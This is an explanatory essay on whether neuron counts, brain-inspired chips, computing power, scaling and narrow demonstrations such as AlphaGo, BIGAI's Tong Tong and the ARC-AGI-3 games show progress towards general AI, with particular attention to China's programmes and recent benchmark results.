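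A few days later Henry Markram, who led a rival brain simulation in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to complain. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reports that he called the announcement a "scam" and a "PR stunt". His scientific objection was to IBM's use of "point neurons", which have no shape and so just add up their inputs. A real neuron has branches covered in channels that let charged particles in and out, and its response depends on where along the branches a signal arrives. Markram said point neurons left out 99.999% of the brain, according to Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009).

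Markram was not a neutral critic, since he had worked with IBM on his own project since 2005. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recounts how the relationship soured when Modha started a competing one. Markram had also said in 2009 that a human brain could be built within ten years, and the outcome of that promise is part of the history of the European Union's Human Brain Project. But Modha had conceded the main point before the announcement, when he said that the simulation did not have the abilities of a cat's brain and described it as a scientific instrument.

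The simulation of a cat-size cortex was also useful for testing the supercomputer. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* reports that a Livermore official welcomed it partly because it used every processor and all the memory, which helped to expose faults. This was a good reason to run the simulation, whether or not it reproduced a cat's behaviour.

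IBM's next product for SyNAPSE was TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking neurons and 256 million synapses, which the company introduced in *Science* in 2014. Tsinghua University later claimed in *Professor Luping Shi's team published a cover paper in Nature* that Tianjic was 20% denser. The published dimensions support this, since TrueNorth has about 2,300 neurons per square millimetre and Tianjic has about 2,800.

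Intel went much further in 2024 with Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven built for Sandia National Laboratories. It links 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and has 1.15 billion neurons. Intel compared this with an owl's brain, but added that the machine was not meant for modelling brains. In August 2025 China's Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, with 960 chips and more than 2 billion neurons, and said the total was close to that of a macaque. A macaque has roughly 1.7 billion neurons in its cortex but more than 6 billion in its whole brain, so the comparison holds only for the cortex.

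The table compares these systems with a human brain of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The synapse figure is uncertain and could be several times higher, which would make the shares in the last column smaller.

| System | Neurons | Share of human neurons | Synapses | Share of human synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat-scale" simulation, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 1.9% | 8.87 trillion | 8.9% |
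| IBM Compass simulation, 2012 | 530 billion | 6.2 times as many | 137 trillion | 1.4 times as many |
| TrueNorth chip, 2014 | 1 million | 1 in 86,000 | 256 million | 1 in 390,000 |
| Tianjic chip, 2019 | 40,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Hala Point, 2024 | 1.15 billion | 1.3% | 128 billion | 0.13% |
| Darwin Monkey, 2025 | Over 2 billion | 2.3% | Over 100 billion | 0.1% |
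| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer, 2025 | About 9 million | 0.01% | 26 billion | 0.03% |

The second row is the most informative. In 2012, IBM used a supercomputer called Sequoia to simulate six times as many neurons as a human brain has, and more synapses. The simulation ran about 1,500 times slower than real time, and its neurons were as simple as TrueNorth's. Despite its size, it did nothing that anyone would call intelligent.

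### What the counts leave out

Synapses are harder to match than neurons. Darwin Monkey has about 50 synapses per neuron, while a human brain has more than 1,000, so the machine has 2.3% as many neurons as a brain but only a thousandth as many synapses.

Neuron counts do not track intelligence even among animals. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex has far fewer neurons than a human's.

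A single biological neuron can also do much more than an artificial one. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained conventional networks to predict when a detailed model of one neuron from a rat's cortex would fire. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this well. The Fugaku simulation includes some of this detail by dividing each neuron into many connected sections, which is why one of the world's fastest supercomputers could handle only about 9 million neurons. If Markram was right about the importance of branches, that simulation is closer to a brain than Darwin Monkey, even though Darwin Monkey has over 200 times as many neurons.

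Researchers still disagree about how much biological detail matters for intelligence. *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours* (2010) identifies what it means to model a cat's brain as the central issue in the dispute between Markram and Modha. Copying the biology closely may not be necessary, since aeroplanes fly without feathers and large language models use neurons even simpler than the ones Markram mocked. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) gave simple spiking neurons the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, and their model correctly predicted which neurons would trigger feeding. The fly has only about 140,000 neurons, and for this purpose their wiring seems to have mattered more than their number or shape.

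Nobody has a complete wiring map of a cat, monkey or human brain, so a machine with as many neurons as one of those brains can't simply copy its connections. A training method has to set them using data or practice, as evolution and experience do in an animal. IBM's TrueNorth chip has about as many neurons as a honeybee. IBM trained it to recognise cars and cyclists in street videos, which it did using very little power, but nobody had trained it to find flowers or navigate home as a honeybee does.

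The designers also have to decide whether learning should continue after training. Tianjic's weights stayed fixed during the ride, so repeating the course would not have improved the bicycle's performance. Intel's Loihi chips can change some of their weights as they run, which is closer to what animals do. But researchers have to supply the rule for changing them, and no known rule would turn a billion untrained spiking neurons into a general intelligence.

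A neuron count also doesn't show whether a system has a body, which many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence needs. The Tianjic chip had a body of sorts in the bicycle it controlled, but it didn't acquire its skills by riding.

### How much computation a brain performs

Neuron counts are a crude measure, so some researchers have estimated how many calculations a computer would need to do what a brain does. The most careful estimate is in Joe Carlsmith's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He counted calculations in FLOPs, which are single operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

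One of Carlsmith's methods counts the spikes that reach synapses. If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spike per second on average, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOPs for the effects of each spike, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. He compared this range with results from other methods, including one based on the computation that artificial systems need to do the work of the retina or visual cortex, and another based on a physical limit on how much computing the brain's energy supply could support.

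Carlsmith concluded that a computer with the right software would more likely than not need no more than 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and he put the chance that it would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He thought this software might be very hard to create.

The table compares real machines with those two figures. The first three speeds come from the standard supercomputer benchmark, which uses high-precision arithmetic. The last two are the manufacturers' figures for less precise arithmetic, which is good enough for most AI.

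| Machine | FLOPs per second | Compared with 10¹⁵ | Compared with 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner, United States, 2008 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | Equal | One millionth |
| Tianhe-1A, China, 2010 | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 times | 2.6 millionths |
| El Capitan, United States, November 2025 | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1,800 times | 0.2% |
| One Nvidia H100 chip, 2022 | 1 × 10¹⁵ | Equal | One millionth |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due late 2026 | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 8,000 times | 0.8% |

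If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the United States has had a fast enough computer since 2008 and China since 2010. A single H100 would also be fast enough, but its 80 gigabytes of memory could not hold 100 trillion synapses, even at one byte each. El Capitan has more than 5,000 terabytes of memory, about 50 times what those synapses would need.

Neither country got AGI when it switched on a fast enough machine, so computation alone is not sufficient. It is possible that no supercomputer is fast enough yet, if Carlsmith's upper figure is right, but he thought that unlikely. Even a machine that performed 10²¹ FLOPs per second would need software. In 2008 nobody knew what program would make Roadrunner think, and having a thousand more Roadrunners would not have shown anyone how to write it.

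### The argument from scaling

Researchers later found programs that turn computation into broad abilities, and then improved them largely by adding more computation. This is a serious objection to treating hardware as mere capacity. If the objection is right, an account of AI that treats hardware this way misses the main lesson of the past fifteen years.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power had repeatedly outperformed programs in which researchers tried to build human knowledge. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

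Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by training models of many sizes to predict the next piece of a text. The error fell smoothly as they added computation. Ten times as much computation reduced the error by about 11%, provided that the model and its training data also grew. Better prediction can also bring practical abilities. OpenAI built GPT-3 that year with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and broadly the same design. The larger model could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without separate training for each task.

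At a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOPs in thirty years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, or about twenty times as much. Supporters of scaling can point out that language models gained broad abilities at about the time their training began to use as much computation as a human upbringing. That may be a coincidence, since language models learn from far more text than anyone could read and much less from acting in the world, but it is still awkward for people who think computation is irrelevant.

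Computation was clearly necessary for these models and probably explains more of their improvement than any other single factor, but it worked together with new algorithms and data. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, in 2017. Without it or something as good, the extra chips would have produced less improvement. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, though they still attributed most of the recent gains to greater computation.

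Size alone can mislead even within this successful approach. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) compared two models that DeepMind had trained with the same amount of computation. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text, and it performed better on most tests. Parameters are a language model's closest equivalent to synapses, so ranking the two by synapse count would have put the weaker model first.

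The evidence for scaling also comes from conventional chips. Developers already have programs that improve when they run on more of that hardware, so Huawei's SuperPoD or a large Nvidia cluster has a plausible connection to more general AI. Neuromorphic machines have no comparable record. Zhejiang University said that Darwin Monkey ran a brain-inspired version of a DeepSeek model, which could reason and solve mathematics problems, but those abilities must come mostly from the original model's training on other chips.

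### Whether spiking networks have had a fair chance

Supporters of neuromorphic chips could answer that conventional networks succeeded because they had suitable hardware first. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker (2020) argues more generally that research ideas often succeed because they suit the computers available at the time. Neural networks were long neglected until researchers found that graphics chips built for video games were good at the necessary multiplications. Spiking networks may likewise be held back by a lack of suitable hardware.

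The best case for Tianjic is probably that it makes combinations of spiking and conventional neural networks easy to try, which is close to the argument Pei and colleagues made. Scientists who have to choose between two incompatible machines tend to stay with the more successful approach. In the digit-recognition experiment, a combined network beat a purely spiking one. It did not beat a conventional network, and its main advantage over that was lower power use.

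The largest recent Chinese experiment with spiking networks, a language model called SpikingBrain, used graphics processors instead of neuromorphic chips. Li Guoqi, who had earlier helped design Tianjic, helped to lead the SpikingBrain team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Chinese Researchers Create Brain-Inspired AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT* (Dou, 2025) reports that the team trained the model on hundreds of processors from the Shanghai company MetaX.

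SpikingBrain inherited much of what conventional scaling had already achieved, although Xinhua's *China unveils brain-inspired AI for next-gen efficient computing* (2025) contrasts it with ChatGPT and other models that depend on ever larger networks, budgets and datasets. According to the team's technical report, the smaller of SpikingBrain's two versions started with the parameters of Qwen, a conventional model from Alibaba, and was then trained further for a relatively short period. This makes SpikingBrain good evidence that spiking methods can make a language model more efficient on long texts, but weak evidence that they can produce one without building on a conventional model.

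Efficiency could still matter a great deal. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centres need as much electricity as a city, and a shortage of power may eventually limit scaling. Suppose a future neuromorphic chip could train language models 12 times as efficiently as a graphics chip, which was Tianjic's smallest advantage in running networks. A laboratory with a fixed electricity supply could then use 12 times as much computation, and by the rule Kaplan and colleagues found, its model's error would fall by about 12%. That would be a worthwhile gain, since a large company might otherwise need several years of construction to achieve something similar. But nobody has shown that such a chip could train a large model, and Tianjic's designers trained its networks before loading them onto the chip.

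### Telling progress from capacity

A hardware milestone is evidence of progress towards general intelligence when it lets people build a system that can handle a wider range of unfamiliar tasks, and when a comparison shows that the hardware helped. GPT-3 met these conditions reasonably well, because its design was close to that of GPT-2 but its developers used far more computation, and it could do many things the smaller model could not.

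Cheaper or faster computing is weaker evidence. It does count when cost or speed limits a method already known to produce broader abilities, as it plainly has for large language models. TianjicX's advantage over the Nvidia board should help engineers build small robots that react quickly, but its connection to AGI depends on the guess that general intelligence will come from running several small networks together.

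Counts of neurons, synapses or operations per second measure only capacity. Even an impressive demonstration shows only capacity if ordinary hardware could repeat it. The choice of chip also does not determine how much a single impressive task can reveal about general ability.

The distinction matters in China, where the 15th Five-Year Plan promises a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" without defining it. A university could match the human neuron count fairly easily. Forty-three copies of Darwin Monkey would have 86 billion neurons. Zhejiang University reports that one machine uses 2,000 watts, so 43 would use about 86 kilowatts, less than one rack of the newest Nvidia chips. They would have about 4% of a brain's synapses, and there is no agreed method of training them. Officials could still announce the result as the first machine on the scale of a human brain and say they had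 kept the promise, without contradicting the plan's wording.

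## Whether narrow demonstrations show progress toward general intelligence

A public demonstration of one impressive skill is probably the most common evidence offered that a programme is making progress towards general intelligence. Tsinghua University used a riderless bicycle in this way for its Tianjic chip, and computer wins at chess or Go have often been treated as evidence of progress for AI as a whole. Such a demonstration shows that a system's makers are closer to building one that can do almost anything only if whatever made the task possible will also help with many other tasks. The audience usually can't tell whether it will.

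### The first-step fallacy

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel complained that AI researchers treated each early success as a first step towards a goal they were bound to reach. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted Bar-Hillel's term for this assumption, the "first-step fallacy". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus on researchers who imagined a continuum with AI at the far end, which let them count every improvement to a program as progress, "no matter how trivial". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey that climbed a tree with progress towards landing on the Moon.

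A monkey that climbs a tree gets a little closer to the Moon, but climbing can take it no further than the top, and going beyond that requires a rocket. Dreyfus thought AI's early methods would similarly stop making progress when they needed common sense, the everyday knowledge that lets a person handle situations nobody has described in advance.

Mitchell lists the idea that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum as the first of four fallacies that make AI researchers overconfident. Her examples of supposed first steps toward general intelligence are GPT-3 and two IBM systems, the question-answering system Watson and Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997. She also thinks people misjudge which tasks are hard. DeepMind's researchers described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains", but the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that charades, which children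 play at parties, was much harder for a machine. A demonstration that looks difficult to people may therefore be relatively easy to build.

Dreyfus and Mitchell show that a successful demonstration needs some further argument before it counts as progress towards general intelligence, and that developers seldom supply one. This doesn't prove that any particular demonstration won't lead to general intelligence.

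### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, explains that audiences are so easily convinced because seeing a person do something well gives them a good idea of what else that person can do, and they apply the same rule to machines. His example is a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could do that would also know roughly how babies are put together and how to pick one up. The program had none of this knowledge, and might have given the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts.

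Brooks's examples are out of date, because today's models can locate the baby in a photograph. They can also explain a chess move in words, which he said the chess programs of 2015 could not do. His point about the audience still holds, because people credited machines with these abilities years before the machines had them.

Standard tests were supposed to be more reliable than demonstrations, since every system faces the same questions. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers treat high scores on a few influential tests as milestones toward flexible, general AI. They argue that the tests can't support this interpretation, because each contains only a specific set of questions that particular people chose. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims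 to hold everything in the world but has only a few rooms of oddly sorted objects and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

A test's name adds to the confusion. Mitchell notes that machines overtook people on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and that similar results led to headlines about computers reading better than humans. The tests covered only limited forms of reading and language understanding, and a machine could often find the right answer from statistical patterns in the wording. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes Raji and colleagues, who call presenting any test as general-purpose "ultimately dangerous and deceptive". That seems too strong for a test whose designers state its limits, but it is a fair warning about a single score on a test with "general" in its name.

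### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a different thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or enough hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula uses the mathematics of information, but for systems that reach the same level of skill it comes down to roughly this:

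**intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]**

The difficulty of generalising is how far the test differs from anything the system has practised. Prior knowledge is the information the system had about the task at the start, and experience is what it gained through practice.

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game and end up equally good at it. In this invented example, the difficulty of generalising is 0.5 for both, and both start with 1 unit of useful knowledge. The first needs 4 units of practice, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.1. The second needs 499 units, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (1 + 499), or 0.001. By Chollet's measure, the first is a hundred times as intelligent as the second, even though they play equally well. If the developers of a third program had foreseen every situation and written a rule for it, its difficulty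 of generalising and its score would both be zero, and its skill would reflect the developers' intelligence.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the puzzles Chollet designed to test his idea, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. But efficiency may not be all there is to intelligence, since an elderly judge may learn slowly and still be wise. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, likes Chollet's definition but doubts that it captures the whole "sprawling intuitive notion".

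### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. In May 2017 a later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, by three games to nil in Wuzhen, China. China's State Council released its AI plan eight weeks later. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor and former head of Google China, called the matches China's "Sputnik moment" in *AI Superpowers* (2018), and many writers have since credited AlphaGo with prompting the plan.

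The dates only partly support accounts that AlphaGo's matches prompted China's AI plan. The Wuzhen match came too late to have started a plan of that length and detail. The Seoul match is a more plausible trigger, but Chinese ministries issued a three-year AI programme just two months after it, which suggests that officials were already interested. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority. To have that effect, it only had to convince officials that the technology was powerful and that foreigners were ahead. The plan mentions general AI only once, which is about what one would expect if they concluded nothing more.

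Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese army, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese military writers took AlphaGo's success as a sign of what AI could do for command decisions in war. This is a clear example of the disputed inference from success at a narrow task to broader ability. In Go, both players see the whole board, the rules never change and a program can replay a lost game any number of times, and none of this is true of war.

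AlphaGo combined neural networks, which suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, with a search through possible continuations. It learned first from about 30 million positions in games between people and then by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games but played itself 4.9 million times in three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. By Chollet's measure, AlphaGo Zero acquired great skill inefficiently.

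In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a free program that uses methods similar to AlphaGo's and normally beats any professional. Other researchers had trained a program to find KataGo's weaknesses, and Pelrine learned its method of slowly surrounding a large group of KataGo's stones while playing elsewhere as a distraction. A human of KataGo's strength would have seen the danger. The games show that Rodney Brooks's distinction between performance and competence applies even within the one game KataGo was built to play.

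AlphaGo's defenders can fairly reply that its method turned out to be more general than the program. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same procedure, although each game needed a separately trained network. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training these programs relied on, later helped improve language models at mathematics and programming. AlphaGo now looks like a step towards more general AI, but nobody could have known that from watching the match in Seoul.

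### What Tong Tong was shown doing

Song-Chun Zhu's institute in Beijing, BIGAI, shares the critics' view of AlphaGo. In *Human Intelligence-Inspired Testing for the Developmental Stages of Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by BIGAI and Peking University, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) class AlphaGo as a specialised system that cannot function outside Go. The institute intended its own demonstration, the virtual child Tong Tong, to avoid this fault.

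In January 2024, BIGAI presented Tong Tong, an animated girl in a simulated home, at an exhibition in Beijing. The South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* reports that when staff programmed Tong Tong to like tidiness, it straightened a crooked picture frame without being told to, and fetched a stool if the frame was too high. When someone spilled milk, it found a towel and wiped it up. Yuan (2024), in *Impact of AI felt throughout five-day event*, reports that staff could adjust several such preferences. Lowering "fullness" made Tong Tong look for food, and raising "tidiness" made it pick up bottles. Its daily training used no more than ten of Nvidia's A100 chips.

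Unlike AlphaGo, which never had to choose its task, Tong Tong chose between possible tasks and combined actions to complete them. Chatbots of the time mostly responded to requests.

The exhibition couldn't show how much of Tong Tong's behaviour the developers had prepared. They built the home, put the stool in it and decided which preferences Tong Tong would have. The language of the presentation added to the problem. The newspaper reported that BIGAI's video claimed Tong Tong has a mind and "its own joy, anger and sorrow", in a passage that used "her". Mitchell revives a useful remedy from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who told researchers in 1976 to stop naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and to try a label like "G0034". If "tidiness" had been called G0034, the audience would have seen an animated figure pick up bottles when staff raised G0034, which is still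 respectable engineering but doesn't suggest a child.

BIGAI nevertheless expresses Tong Tong's progress as a child's age. The Beijing Municipal Government (2024) said that the institute's own test put the first version at three to four years old. BIGAI showed a second version in March 2025, and Global Times (2025) put it at five to six, up from two to three at its debut, which is a year younger than the age reported in 2024. Yin, Lu and Li (2025) reported in *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach Age-6 Level by Year-End* that the researchers expected it to reach the full level of a six-year-old by late 2025. The third version appeared in March 2026, and He Liang (何亮, 2026) put it at five to six in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* ("Version 3.0 of the first general intelligent agent, Tong Tong, appears"). Tong Tong may well have improved during that year, but its age on the institute's scale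 did not rise and fell short of the forecast.

Officials didn't wait for firmer evidence. A BIGAI brochure says that Tong Tong earned a mention in the Beijing government's work report for 2024.

### How the institute proposes to test it

The Tong Test, which produced the first of these ages, is based on a reasonable objection to ordinary tests, that no fixed number of tasks can show a system is general. Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Tong Test* that if 100 tasks are too few, 101 are hardly enough. They conclude that a general system must cope with an unlimited range of tasks that nobody has defined in advance. They also require it to set itself tasks, act on values that agree with human ones, understand cause and effect, and have a real or virtual body.

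Each task in the test is a pair of situations, one at the start and one at the end, such as an empty cup and a full one. Software can generate endless tasks by varying the rooms, objects and people. The test rates a system from level one to five in vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning, and gives it a separate level for values. To test for values, the examiners set no goal. They might leave a cup at the edge of a table and see whether the system moves it somewhere safer.

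Newly generated scenes have an advantage over a fixed list of tasks because they make it harder for developers to train a system on the answers. But an unlimited number of tasks can still cover a narrow range. A generator that rearranges cups, tables and relatives will keep producing household tasks, but it will never produce a task such as drafting a contract. The Tong Test also requires a body, so a program without one would fail even if it outperformed every living mathematician. Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence requires a body, and the test settles that question by definition.

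In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, welcomed such tests as "useful tools to play with" but said they were not definitive measurements, since general intelligence is not a precise quantity like temperature.

The 2026 study put part of the idea into practice. The researchers asked the parents of 333 young children to rate them on 124 kinds of behaviour. They chose eight household tasks, leaving out any that were too easy for machines, such as counting to ten. They then connected four large models to a simulated home, gave each model every task ten times and marked the results by hand. The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o, came close to six-year-olds only at packing a suitcase, and did worst at building with blocks, doing jigsaw puzzles and cleaning a room.

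The comparison is weaker than it appears because the children's scores came mainly from parents' opinions, while the models' scores came from attempting the task. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest observing children directly. Their newest model dated from April 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. Peng and colleagues also did not report a score for Tong Tong.

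In May 2026 Beijing's market regulator turned the approach into a voluntary city standard for testing AGI in the home. The standard took effect on 1 September. BIGAI drafted it with Peking University, Alibaba, iFlytek and others. It includes sample results for children and two unnamed models.

| Task | Children | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a suitcase | 52% | 55% | 5% |
| Understanding what buttons do | 74% | 40% | 33% |
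| Tidying a desk | 69% | 30% | 13% |
| Choosing a present | 57% | 29% | 34% |
| Sorting and counting objects | 70% | 33% | 27% |
| Building with blocks | 74% | 13% | 20% |
| Cleaning a room | 50% | 24% | 15% |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 88% | 15% | 16% |

Testers usually score generality by taking a system's average across tasks and subtracting the standard deviation as a penalty for unevenness. Model 1 averages 0.299 with a standard deviation of 0.127, so it scores 0.172. Model 2 scores 0.108, and the children score about 0.55. The penalty is sensible because a system that is excellent at one task and very poor at the rest isn't general. But it can produce odd rankings at the bottom of the scale. A system that got exactly 20% on every task would score 0.2 and beat Model 1, despite being worse at six of the eight tasks.

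A second score covers tasks that the system sets itself, which nobody was supposed to define in advance. But the score depends partly on how closely the wording of those tasks resembles a list of real household needs, which the drafters suggest compiling beforehand from experts, user research or data.

The standard also defines 通用人工智能 (given in English as "artificial general intelligence") as AI that learns and generalises efficiently and can set itself tasks that nobody has specified and complete them in a complex and changing environment. None of China's national documents is so explicit. To meet this definition, AI must be more than a versatile tool, but it need not reach human level. Because BIGAI led the drafting, the definition is good evidence that Zhu's idea of general intelligence has reached an official text, but it is weak evidence of what the Politburo means by the phrase.

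### When a narrow task did lead somewhere

The best reply to all these critics is the history of language models, which gained broad abilities from training on a single task, predicting text. In 2021, Mitchell listed the description of GPT-3 as a "step toward general intelligence" among her examples of the fallacy, but that description now looks fair. Brooks has also conceded a little. In an interview that KOAA quotes, he said large language models were "a little surprising", though he took them to show how much of human language is rote.

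Learning to predict text could lead to general abilities because the task is narrow only in form. Following the mathematics helps a model predict the last line of a proof, and keeping track of the suspects helps it predict the name a detective is about to announce. People have written about nearly everything they do, so a model that gets better at prediction has to learn something about nearly all of it. AlphaGo also had a single objective, but its experience was limited to Go. Tong Tong's simulated home provides a range of experience somewhere between the two.

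This history shows that narrow and general intelligence can lie on one continuum. It doesn't justify inferring general progress from an impressive demonstration, because supporters of Deep Blue and Watson made the same inference with as much confidence. Observers could see at the time that GPT-3 was different, because outsiders could type in tasks that its developers had never considered, and it managed some of them. The version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul could not play other games, such as draughts.

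Better evidence comes from tasks that the developers have neither chosen nor seen, with a human comparison and a record of the resources used. Peng and colleagues mention a strict version proposed by Xu and Ren, in which developers can't perceive the test world before the test begins, so they can't build in their own solutions.

### Two graded definitions of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed rating performance and generality separately. A system's level depends on how it compares with people who have the relevant skill.

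| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
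| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

This scheme handles AlphaGo well, since it can rank the program near the top of the narrow column and leave it out of the general one. It doesn't include physical tasks, so Morris and colleagues could count a disembodied program as AGI where Zhu's institute would not. They also didn't supply a set of tests. Researchers agree that models have improved greatly since 2023, but two of them could still place the same 2026 model at different levels by choosing different tasks.

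In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory and vision. They took the list from research on human intelligence, supplied tests for the abilities, and made each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%.

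GPT-5's total combines full marks for mathematics with none for storing new long-term memories. An adult with that profile would need constant care. The total also depends on weighting the ten abilities equally, and someone who thought learning mattered more than knowledge would have scored GPT-5 well below halfway. Beijing's formula would have given it a much lower score because its abilities are so uneven. The ten abilities do not include movement, and the test does not measure whether a system can do a job.

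### Learning unfamiliar games

The test closest to Chollet's idea is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation, an organisation he co-founded, released in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. People can solve all of the games, which rely only on basic ideas that young children already have, such as objects and movement.

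*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures "action efficiency" by counting the moves a player needs the first time it plays a game. If the typical person takes 40 moves and a model takes 160, the model is a quarter as efficient. The number of moves is a proxy for experience in Chollet's formula.

In the spring, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September when OpenAI's own software managed its memory, and 62.7% with a basic set-up that let it keep only its own written notes. With OpenAI's software and the most reasoning time, it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. On ARC Prize's results page, GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, with Google's Gemini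 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

This result is much stronger evidence of generality than a Go match, because the games were new to the models and nobody explained them. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but it was wrong. It calls the result a step change but declines to call Astra AGI. Unlike most situations in life, the games are small and predictable, and each has a fixed goal.

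The score also omits prior knowledge and cost. The move count covers only the experience a model gains during the game, while Chollet's formula also counts prior knowledge, of which a frontier model has a great deal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already warned, about an earlier version of the test, that models reason best where their knowledge is good, and that this creates new ways for a test to leak into training. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while people received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they finished.

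A critic could also say that the puzzles are another narrow task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions like Chollet's may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle, while definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them.

DeepSeek's best listed score on ARC-AGI-3 is only 5.81%, for a small model from October. Kimi K3, which had seemed to close much of the gap between Chinese and American models, has no listed score on that test. On the previous version, it scored 60.4%, against 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in the same month. The results page doesn't list the set-up used for each company's model, so the scores may somewhat exaggerate the gap, but it is too large for differences in set-up to explain entirely.

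### Paid work and research

If success on unfamiliar games carried over to everything else, a model that had mastered them should also be able to do paid work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game design. Human judges decide whether a client would find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

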